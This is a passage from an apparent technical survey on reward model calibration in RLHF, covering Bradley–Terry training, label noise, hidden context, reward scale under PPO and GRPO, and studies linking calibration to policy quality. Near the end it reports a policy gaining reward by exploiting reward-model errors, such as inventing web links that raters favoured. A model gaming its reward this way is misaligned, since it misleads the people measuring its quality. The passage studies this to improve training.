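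In practice, training stops long before the gaps become infinite. The slope of the loss also shrinks as a pair's gap widens, and is only 0.007 at a gap of 5. Bai and colleagues typically went through their data just once, so the reward model could not memorise a pair's label and then widen the gap on later passes. This and the noise in their crowdworkers' choices probably helped to keep Anthropic's early reward models close to calibrated.

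### Why noisy labels can lower the measured error

In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's training labels cut the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086. The effect follows from what flipping does to the frequencies that the reward model learns. If a share $q$ of the original labels favour answer A, then after flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels at random the proportion becomes

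$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q)$$

When 30% of the labels are flipped ($\varepsilon = 0.3$), the frequency with which A is preferred falls from 0.95 to 0.68, or from 0.60 to 0.54. A is still preferred in both cases, so the ranking stays correct, but the score gaps shrink. Across four datasets and four base models, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy at this flip rate.

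A reward model that perfectly learned the label frequencies after flipping would be underconfident on clean test labels, predicting 0.68 where it should predict 0.95. The ECE fell because the original reward model was overconfident, and the noise partly offset this by pulling its predictions towards 0.5.

As Shen and colleagues added noise, predictions collapsed towards 0.5 faster for Anthropic's data and for votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena than for the other two datasets. They suggest that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with. A low ECE on such data may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the reward model.

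### Disagreement that the reward model cannot see

Annotators often disagree for lasting reasons, which random flips don't capture because they treat all annotators alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the person is or which instructions they had. Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

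Suppose that 80% of users prefer the answer without the grant, by 1 unit of utility (how much an answer is worth to a person), and 20% prefer the answer with it, by 10 units. On average, the answer with the grant is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 units. But the reward model is trained only on users' choices, 80% of which favor the answer without the grant, so it scores that answer 1.4 points higher. That gap implies a probability of 0.8, which is perfectly calibrated. Calibration can't correct this problem because the choices don't record how much an answer matters to each person.

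With three or more answers, hidden disagreement can also damage calibration itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to appear. The reason is visible from the slope of the loss. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. Ignoring any penalty on large scores, the loss is lowest when, for every answer $a$,

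$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Training therefore matches each answer's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against each other answer. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Predicted probability |
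|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 0.42 |
| A or C | 60% | 0.78 |
| B or C | 100% | 0.82 |

Each prediction is wrong by 0.18, and the reward model ranks B above A although most people prefer A. More data would not help, because no set of three scores can reproduce these frequencies. Anthropic's mixed data have a similar hidden context, since some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. That might explain why reward models trained on the mixture were less well calibrated, though Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

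Win rates can differ greatly from other probabilities, as they did in one experiment with a simulated robot. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube. The model gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes, and its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened. The Bradley–Terry loss used the logarithms of the model's own probabilities as scores.

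This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated versions of a push. In the main runs, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.002 to about 0.04 for the 12 outcomes and from 0.015 to between 0.08 and 0.10 for hazards. An outcome that never happens can still resemble one that often does, so it wins many comparisons against less similar candidates and gains probability. More comparisons did not remove the error. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes.

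Shi and colleagues worked in a setting far from that of a reward model. They wanted to know how often each outcome occurs, while a reward model only has to predict which of two answers wins. Their results therefore don't show how large a reward model's calibration error usually is. They also studied only one language model, one judge and one simulated task.

One result applies to reward models because it concerns which pairs the judge compares. Most of the candidates came from the model's own predictions, so some pairs were much more common than others. With this imbalance, the scores that minimised the loss no longer followed the Borda count in 107 of 153 cases. Preference datasets have a similar imbalance between kinds of pair. When annotators disagree in ways that a single score cannot capture, the choice of pairs to label can change which answer the reward model ranks first.

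### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes two ways a reward model's inputs can differ from its training data. In prompt shift, users ask about things the training data did not cover. In response shift, the prompts are familiar but the responses come from a different source, such as another language model or an updated policy.

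LeVine and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model after machine-translating the English texts, the English summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They averaged the results over the three languages.

| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
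| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar prompts did little harm and slightly improved calibration. Unfamiliar answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than a third. If the reward model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 0.87 on the English summaries and 0.86 on the translated ones, so its confidence barely fell even though it made more mistakes.

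LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary how unfamiliar the summaries were. When they changed a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. Translating the summaries had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words. When they changed many words, confidence fell too, and the ECE dropped below its level on the original summaries. By then the summaries were close to nonsense, and LeVine and colleagues doubt that the original preference labels still applied. The ECE was low because the reward model could no longer tell the summaries apart and gave probabilities near 0.5.

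The study covers one reward model and one task, and scrambled words are a crude substitute for the answers of a new language model. Its most worrying result is that the reward model was least reliable, but still confident, on answers that were only slightly unfamiliar. A policy produces such answers early in training, as soon as its output begins to differ from the replies that people compared.

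## How does the size of the reward affect what the policy learns?

Policy training uses a reward model's scores directly, without converting them into probabilities. An overconfident reward model, whose score gaps are too wide, therefore gives the policy too large a reward for replacing one answer with another. The effect depends on the KL penalty, the training algorithm, and whether the gaps are too wide on all prompts or only some.

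### The best policy for a given reward

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which DPO relies on, takes only a few steps to derive. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward fits inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

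The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, turns it into one, called $\pi^*$, and leaves a constant behind:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

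For any two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,A) - r(x,B))/\beta}$$

Training to the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by a factor that depends only on their score gap and β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, and A scores one point higher. With β at 1, the odds become 2.7 to 1, and the policy writes A with probability 0.73. This is the Bradley–Terry probability, so the policy writes A as often as the reward model predicts people will prefer it. With β at 0.1, the score gap divided by β is 10, so the odds are about 22,000 to 1 and the probability is 0.99995. The policy then almost never writes B, although the reward model predicts that people would prefer it 27% of the time.

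Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches the optimum. Anthropic's early β of 0.001 would make the exponent 1,000 for the same gap, and a policy at that optimum would almost always write its highest-scoring answer. With such a weak penalty, the result depends heavily on how fast the scores change the policy before training ends.

### Uniform and uneven errors

Multiplying every score by $s$ changes the exponent from $r/\beta$ to $sr/\beta$, which is the same as dividing β by $s$. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. If a reward model's score gaps are all twice as wide as they should be, a developer can double β to get the policy that calibrated scores would have produced.

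Developers may correct for an overconfident reward model without knowing it, because many of them try several values of β and keep the policy that works best. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) did this for each of their rewards in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. If the reward model is overconfident, such a search will find a larger β. This correction works only if the model exaggerates every reward gap by the same factor. If small gaps are accurate and large ones are too wide, no single β is right for both.

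A single β also can't correct errors that vary by prompt. Suppose the correct reward gap between two answers equally likely under the reference model is 1 on every prompt, but the reward model doubles it on prompts about safety. With β at 1, the policy produces the better answer with probability 0.73 on ordinary prompts and 0.88 on safety prompts. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.11 on ordinary prompts and 0.33 on safety prompts, where the reward model is overconfident. Raising β to 2 brings the probability on safety prompts back to 0.73 but lowers it to 0.62 on ordinary prompts.

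With β at 0.1, both probabilities are close to 1, so the doubling does little harm here, but it can matter a lot when the higher-scoring answer is rare. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request once in 100,000 attempts, and the refusal scores one point more than the usual reply. The optimal policy refuses 18% of the time. If the reward model doubles the gap, the policy refuses more than 99.9% of the time.

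Matrenok and colleagues changed the scale from prompt to prompt on purpose. They worked on mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and wanted to raise the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. They proved that the best policy for this goal is the one that ordinary training reaches if the reward on each prompt is multiplied by

$$k\,(1 - p^*)^{k-1}$$

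where $p^*$ is the share of attempts that the optimal policy gets right. With $k = 4$, a correct answer earns 0.004 on a problem that this policy solves 90% of the time, and 2.9 on one that it solves 10% of the time. Applying the inverse factor to β on each prompt gives exactly the same optimum.

They trained two models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on a harder competition, AIME 2026. Policies trained with $k$ above 1 usually gained less on the first attempt than policies trained with equal rewards, but overtook them when each model could make many attempts. The rewards came from an answer checker rather than a reward model, but the experiment shows that a scale factor can change what a policy learns even when it leaves the order of answers on every prompt unchanged.

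### Which algorithms use the size of the score?

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores within a prompt, so overconfidence on safety prompts doesn't affect which answer it picks. On average, the best of 16 answers scores higher than about 94% of the policy's answers, however wide the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

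PPO uses the size of the score. If every reward doubles, the advantages grow too, and an unchanged KL penalty counts for half as much relative to the reward. But most implementations rescale the rewards or advantages. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe two such steps in their reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarisation. PPO "whitens" the advantages in each small batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It can also divide the rewards by their standard deviation.

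A batch contains answers to many prompts, so whitening removes the overall scale but keeps the differences in scale between prompts. GRPO also removes those differences, because it divides by the standard deviation of the answers to one prompt. The table shows the advantages for one ordinary prompt with a score gap of 1 and one safety prompt whose gap the reward model has doubled to 2. Each prompt has two answers, and the PPO row assumes the value function predicts each prompt's average score exactly.

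| Method | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus the prompt's average | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| PPO with whitening over both prompts | ±0.63 | ±1.26 |
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 |

Without the reward model's error, whitening would have given ±1 on both prompts. The error therefore strengthens the push on the safety prompt and weakens it on the ordinary one.

The effect of reward size also depends on when the KL penalty is subtracted. If PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward and then whitens the advantages, whitening rescales both by the same factor, so an overconfident reward model still has the effect of a smaller β. *PPO-max*, the recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), standardises the rewards before subtracting the penalty. β then sets the size of the penalty relative to the standard deviation of the reward, so doubling all the scores doesn't change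 what the policy learns.

PPO-max also clips the standardised rewards, which keeps each one within a fixed distance of the average. One of the limits tested was 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of answers would reach that limit, and the policy would learn little more than whether an answer was better or worse than average. Looser limits let the policy change more and earn higher rewards, but human evaluators did not necessarily prefer the results. The paper recommends combining a loose limit with other constraints, such as the KL penalty.

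Rescaling alone seems to matter less than clipping. *Secrets of RLHF* found similar training curves with and without dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation. Huang and colleagues found that whitening the rewards led to shorter summaries that a GPT judge preferred less often, but the preference gap largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length.

### Should GRPO divide by the spread?

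GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, so errors in the scale of the rewards don't affect the advantages, whether they apply to every prompt or only some. The division also removes correct information about how clear a preference is. Four answers with scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 get advantages of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, the same as answers with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. If the reward model is calibrated, the answers in the first group are almost equally good, yet GRPO pushes the policy just as hard on both prompts.

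Gaps that small may be mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as the answer's true value plus a random error. If the true values on a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors have one of 0.3, then 90% of the variance in the scores is noise, which GRPO amplifies when it rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related bound. For a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error of a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes that minimum 100 times larger.

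Several variants leave out the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three well-known methods. GRPO includes this division, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") omits it, and DAPO changes which groups of answers contribute to training. Without the division, prompts with larger score gaps again affect the policy more strongly, whether those gaps reflect useful distinctions or errors in the reward model's scale.

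Li and colleagues tested the change with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a Bradley–Terry reward model. Dropping the division raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from another benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. GPT-4o judged both comparisons. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, which fits their explanation that it does harm when rewards are noisy and close together.

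*AlphaBet* (2026) found a different kind of damage in language models trained to forecast events, with the Brier score or log score of each forecast as the reward. Under both rewards, GRPO's division made the forecasts worse, though their accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the decline came from poorer calibration (here, agreement between forecast probabilities and how often events occur), because the forecasts became too extreme.

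For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a group of forecasts are all close to some value $q$. Under the Brier score, the reward for moving a forecast slightly upwards is proportional to $1-q$ if the event occurs, and the penalty is proportional to $q$ if it does not. On average these balance when $0.7(1-q) = 0.3q$, so $q = 0.7$, the correct forecast. Dividing by the spread of the rewards makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The forecast is then pushed up 70% of the time, whatever the value of $q$, so it keeps rising towards 1.

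In other experiments, keeping the division helped or made little difference. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, compared with 0% without the division, although the average accuracy of the calls was nearly the same. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared GRPO variants on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 80 training steps, the variant without the division or a correction for length gained between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points, no more than the difference between two random seeds.

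*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards because this adapts the size of each update to the prompt, which a standard deviation taken over all prompts cannot do. This argument is strongest when a checker supplies the rewards and a narrow spread means that the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With a learned reward model, a narrow spread can also mean that the answers are about equally good, in which case a full-sized update has little benefit.

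### How raw scores overpay for easy wins

Even perfectly calibrated scores are awkward to use as rewards because they measure preference in log-odds, and equal increases in log-odds can correspond to very different increases in how often people prefer an answer.

| Score gap over a comparison answer | Extra reward | Win probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 50% to 88% | 38 points |
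| From 3 to 5 | 2 | 95% to 99% | 4 points |

Training on raw scores rewards the policy equally for polishing an answer that already wins and for repairing one that often loses, provided both changes raise the score by the same amount. If polishing is easier, training will favour it, although few people would notice the improvement.

Wang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two answers beat a reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. If the reference answer is already good, people would see little difference between the two, but their scores differ by 2.3. At the optimum, the policy's odds of writing the better answer rather than the other rise tenfold with β at 1, and by a factor of about ten billion with β at 0.1. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

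The way reward models learn supports that doubt. The training loss is nearly flat when the gap between two responses' rewards is wide, so correctly ranked pairs do little to determine how wide the gap should be. Wide gaps are also hard to test, because it takes a large test set to distinguish their error rates reliably. If the model is calibrated, people should prefer the lower-scoring response in about five of 100 pairs at a gap of 3 and about one at a gap of 5. The policy can therefore get a lot of reward in the range where the data provide the least evidence about how large the reward should be.

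Whether it is a mistake to give equal rewards for equal gains in score depends on the goal. A gain of 2 points would deserve the same reward anywhere on the scale if scores measured how much an answer is worth to people. They don't, because they are learned from people's choices, and a slight improvement that everyone notices produces as wide a gap in score as a large one. If the goal is to beat the reference model as often as possible, *InfAlign* proves that the best policy under a KL penalty comes from using each answer's win rate as the reward, meaning the probability that it beats the reference model's own answers. Win rates cannot exceed 1, so an answer that already wins nearly every comparison can gain almost nothing more. Other transformations of the score, including one that Wang and colleagues propose, also reduce the reward for widening a large gap.

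### Why small gaps slow learning

Narrow score gaps have a cost of their own. Razin and colleagues study the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

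If all the likely answers score close to the policy's average, their advantages are small and each changes the policy only slightly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to real quality as well as to the reward model's own score, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

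A second theorem shows that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, there is always a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve real quality, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training improves it quickly. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model gives a much higher score to a single good answer and gets most of the other comparisons wrong. Both theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, which real training can only approximate.

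Razin and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100%. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

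| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed version improved real quality, as measured by ArmoRM, much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Across the six reward models, the gain in real quality after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Six models, one of them built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, are too few to show how accuracy relates to quality in general. In the first passes, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, however, quality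 under the learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the more accurate reward models tended to reach a given quality with less drift from the reference model.

These results complicate the case against overconfidence, because wide score gaps make a policy learn faster. If people split 55 to 45 between two of a policy's typical answers, the calibrated gap is only 0.2, and the policy will learn slowly from that pair. But when every gap is too wide by the same factor, a developer can correct the scores and keep the same speed by raising the learning rate. Halving every score and β halves the whole objective, so plain gradient training follows the same path at half the speed, and doubling the learning rate restores the speed. When gaps are too wide on some prompts, the policy learns faster on those prompts whether or not the reward model ranks the right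 answer first.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that gives one policy's answers widely different scores may give another's nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies and found that the best choice varied by policy. Of the four, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the rise did not lead to better answers as measured by ArmoRM.

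## Does a better calibrated reward model train a better policy?

The most direct evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who compared reward models with nearly equal accuracy but different calibration errors. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with the better calibrated reward models to be better. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should judge reward models by expected calibration error (ECE) as well as accuracy. But their training method ignores the size of the scores, so something other than score size must explain the better policies.

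### How MORE balances five datasets

The reward models learned from five sets of human choices: Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, OpenAssistant conversations, WebGPT's answers to factual questions, and OpenAI's summaries. The choices in these datasets favor different qualities. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset, averaging the models' scores gave only 55% to 58% accuracy across the five test sets for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

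They describe each score as the sum of a shared reward, which reflects preferences common to all the datasets, and a "reward drift" peculiar to one dataset. Since the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as score gaps widen, ordinary training enlarges the drift along with the shared part. Their method, Multi-Objective Reward learning (MORE), is meant to limit this. Each training step works as follows:

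1. Draw 16 pairs from each dataset, 80 in all.
2. For each dataset $i$, calculate the gradient $g_i$ of the loss, using only the parameters of the final layer, which outputs the score. A gradient over billions of parameters would cost too much.
3. Find the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i\, g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

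4. Multiply each dataset's loss by its weight and update the whole reward model.

For example, suppose two datasets have perpendicular gradients with lengths of 1 and 3. With equal weights, a small step lowers the second dataset's loss nine times as fast as the first's. MORE uses the shortest weighted combination of the gradients, which here has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers both losses at the same rate. This stops one dataset from dominating an update. It is less clear whether MORE specifically removes drift, because the calculation uses the whole gradient and cannot separate drift from shared preferences.

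Zeng and colleagues compared MORE with ordinary training on a random mixture of the same data. For each reward model, they had Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, write four answers to each of Anthropic's training prompts, then fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers, with each pair presented in both orders. They counted a comparison as a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

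| Reward model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Helpful perplexity | Harmless perplexity | MORE wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Mixture | 64.8% | 0.018 | 15.3 | 8.2 | |
| | MORE | 64.3% | 0.011 | 12.7 | 8.4 | 44% / 22% / 34% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Mixture | 66.6% | 0.015 | 16.8 | 8.4 | |
| | MORE | 65.9% | 0.008 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 45% / 21% / 34% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mixture | 72.4% | 0.028 | 16.9 | 8.7 | |
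| | MORE | 72.3% | 0.014 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 45% / 23% / 32% |

MORE cut the ECE by 38% to 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, and its policies won by 10 to 13 points. With 300 test prompts, a ten-point lead would be about two standard errors, so the agreement across three base models is stronger evidence than the result for any one of them.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. MORE's policies had much lower perplexity on helpfulness text than the policies trained with the mixture, which were no better on average than the original Alpaca (15.5). On harmlessness text, MORE's policies had higher perplexity than the mixture's in all three cases, but still lower than the original Alpaca's (12.7).

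### Why score size cannot explain the result

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. Halving every score of the mixture-trained reward model would therefore change its ECE, but Alpaca would still train on the same answers. MORE could have produced a different policy only if it ranked some of Alpaca's answers differently.

The near-equal accuracies don't rule this out. Two reward models that are each right on 65% of pairs can disagree on up to 70% of them. Also, the accuracy figures come from test pairs in Anthropic's data, whose replies were written by language models other than Alpaca. One reward model could match another on those pairs and still do better on Alpaca's answers.

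MORE's low ECE may therefore have accompanied some other improvement. By balancing the datasets, MORE may have learned fewer quirks of any one dataset, which would help it judge answers from an unfamiliar model. The smallest reward model offers slight evidence of this, since its average accuracy over all five test sets rose from 62.4% to 63.3%, but the accuracy of the two larger ones barely changed. MORE may also have favoured answers that were more helpful but less harmless, as the perplexities suggest. GPT-4's verdict would then depend on how many test prompts needed a helpful answer and how many needed a cautious one.

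The calibration differences are also very small. Each ECE in the table averages the values for the helpfulness and harmlessness test sets, which contain about 2,300 pairs each. With that many pairs and predictions spread evenly over two bins, a perfectly calibrated reward model would have an ECE of about 0.01 by chance. Both of MORE's Pythia models are at about that level, and the mixture-trained ones are slightly above it. The clearest difference is for LLaMA2-7B.

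Errors this small should have little effect, even under an algorithm that uses the size of the scores. If a reward model has a confidence of 0.66 on pairs it gets right 65% of the time, its score gaps are about 7% too wide. A developer could correct that by raising β from 0.1 to 0.107.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher ECE of ordinary training to "over-rewarding", a tendency to give extreme scores. Their figures for the Pythia models show little sign that MORE reduced it. On helpfulness pairs, the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture gave unusually wide gaps to 198 correctly ranked pairs, with an average gap of 0.62. With MORE, it did so for 195 pairs, with an average gap of 0.64.

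These gaps are also hard to reconcile with the reported ECEs. A gap of 0.62 implies a confidence of 0.65, and most pairs had narrower gaps, so the average confidence should be well below 0.65. But the reward model was right on 66% of the pairs, so it should have been clearly underconfident, with an ECE far above the reported 0.015, unless the gaps and the ECE were calculated on different scales.

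In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B reward models with MORE on two to five of the datasets. As they added datasets, the ECE on Anthropic's data fell, and the reward models with lower ECEs produced better policies. But each new dataset also changes which answers the reward model ranks highest, so this experiment has the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between calibration and policy quality needs testing with other training algorithms.

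### Two later comparisons

In *ACE-RLHF*, Rahman, Kumar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same link in a tool that gives programming students hints as questions. They combined two language models with two ways of using a reward model, PPO and best-of-5 sampling, and compared the hints with reference replies. The table gives the BERT F1 score, which measures how similar the hints are in meaning to the reference replies.

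| Set-up | Reward model's ECE | Basic problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PPO | 0.121 | 44.6 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5, PPO | 0.245 | 36.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, best-of-5 | 0.280 | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3.5, best-of-5 | 0.325 | 33.9 | 64.1 |

The set-up with the lowest ECE did best on basic problems but worst on competition problems, where the set-up with the highest ECE did best. The language model and the method also differ between set-ups, so we can't infer much about calibration from either column. GPT-3.5 may simply be better at the harder problems.

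Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran a better controlled comparison in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using a judge's estimated probability that the answer was correct as the reward. Calibration here therefore means agreement with correctness, not with people's preferences. They compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One judge's probability came from a layer trained for making decisions, and the other's came from the model's ordinary token probabilities. They gave both judges the same prompt and adjusted both judges' probabilities using the same 1,024 labelled answers. They trained with GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward mattered.

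| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 72.2% |
| Random | | 72.8% |
| Token-probability judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Decision judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | | 76.9% |

Halving the calibration error was associated with a gain of 1.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the decision judge, ran each set-up only once and make no claim about which judge trains a better policy. Even a clear gain could not have been attributed to calibration alone, because the decision judge also ranked answers better. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, it put that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the other judge.

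GRPO may also have made part of the calibration error harmless. On average, the decision judge's rewards were too low by 0.04 to 0.06 and the other judge's by 0.09 to 0.13. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so an error that lowers the reward for every answer to a prompt by the same amount has no effect on training. Also, in 57% of groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, which left little for either judge to distinguish.

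### Does calibration survive training?

A reward model that is well calibrated on its test pairs may still give a policy's answers the wrong scores once training has changed them. Bai and colleagues tested this in 2022 by splitting Anthropic's comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies with one, the train model, and scored the answers with the other, the test model. If a policy were improving, the scores from both models should rise together.

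The two scores agreed closely at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the train model giving the higher scores. By then, some of the policy's reward was coming from errors peculiar to the train model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained with a small reward model eventually scored poorly when evaluated by a 52-billion-parameter one.

This test probably underestimates the problem. Both reward models were trained on ratings from the same crowdworkers, who often liked replies with web links that did not work. A policy that learned to invent links could therefore score well on both. Bai and colleagues note that such shared errors make the experiment inconclusive.

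For a more direct check, they had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. They converted the results to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A one-point gap in reward model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The policy improved substantially, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

Bai and colleagues suggest three reasons. One is that during the reward model's evaluation, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' test the competing policies wrote every reply. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared.

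Another reason is that score gaps may not add up. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 88% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, each preference corresponds to a score gap of about 2, so A scores about 4 points above C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues would expect the true gap to be smaller. A policy that has improved in many small steps could therefore look much better than it is, even if the reward model measured each step correctly.

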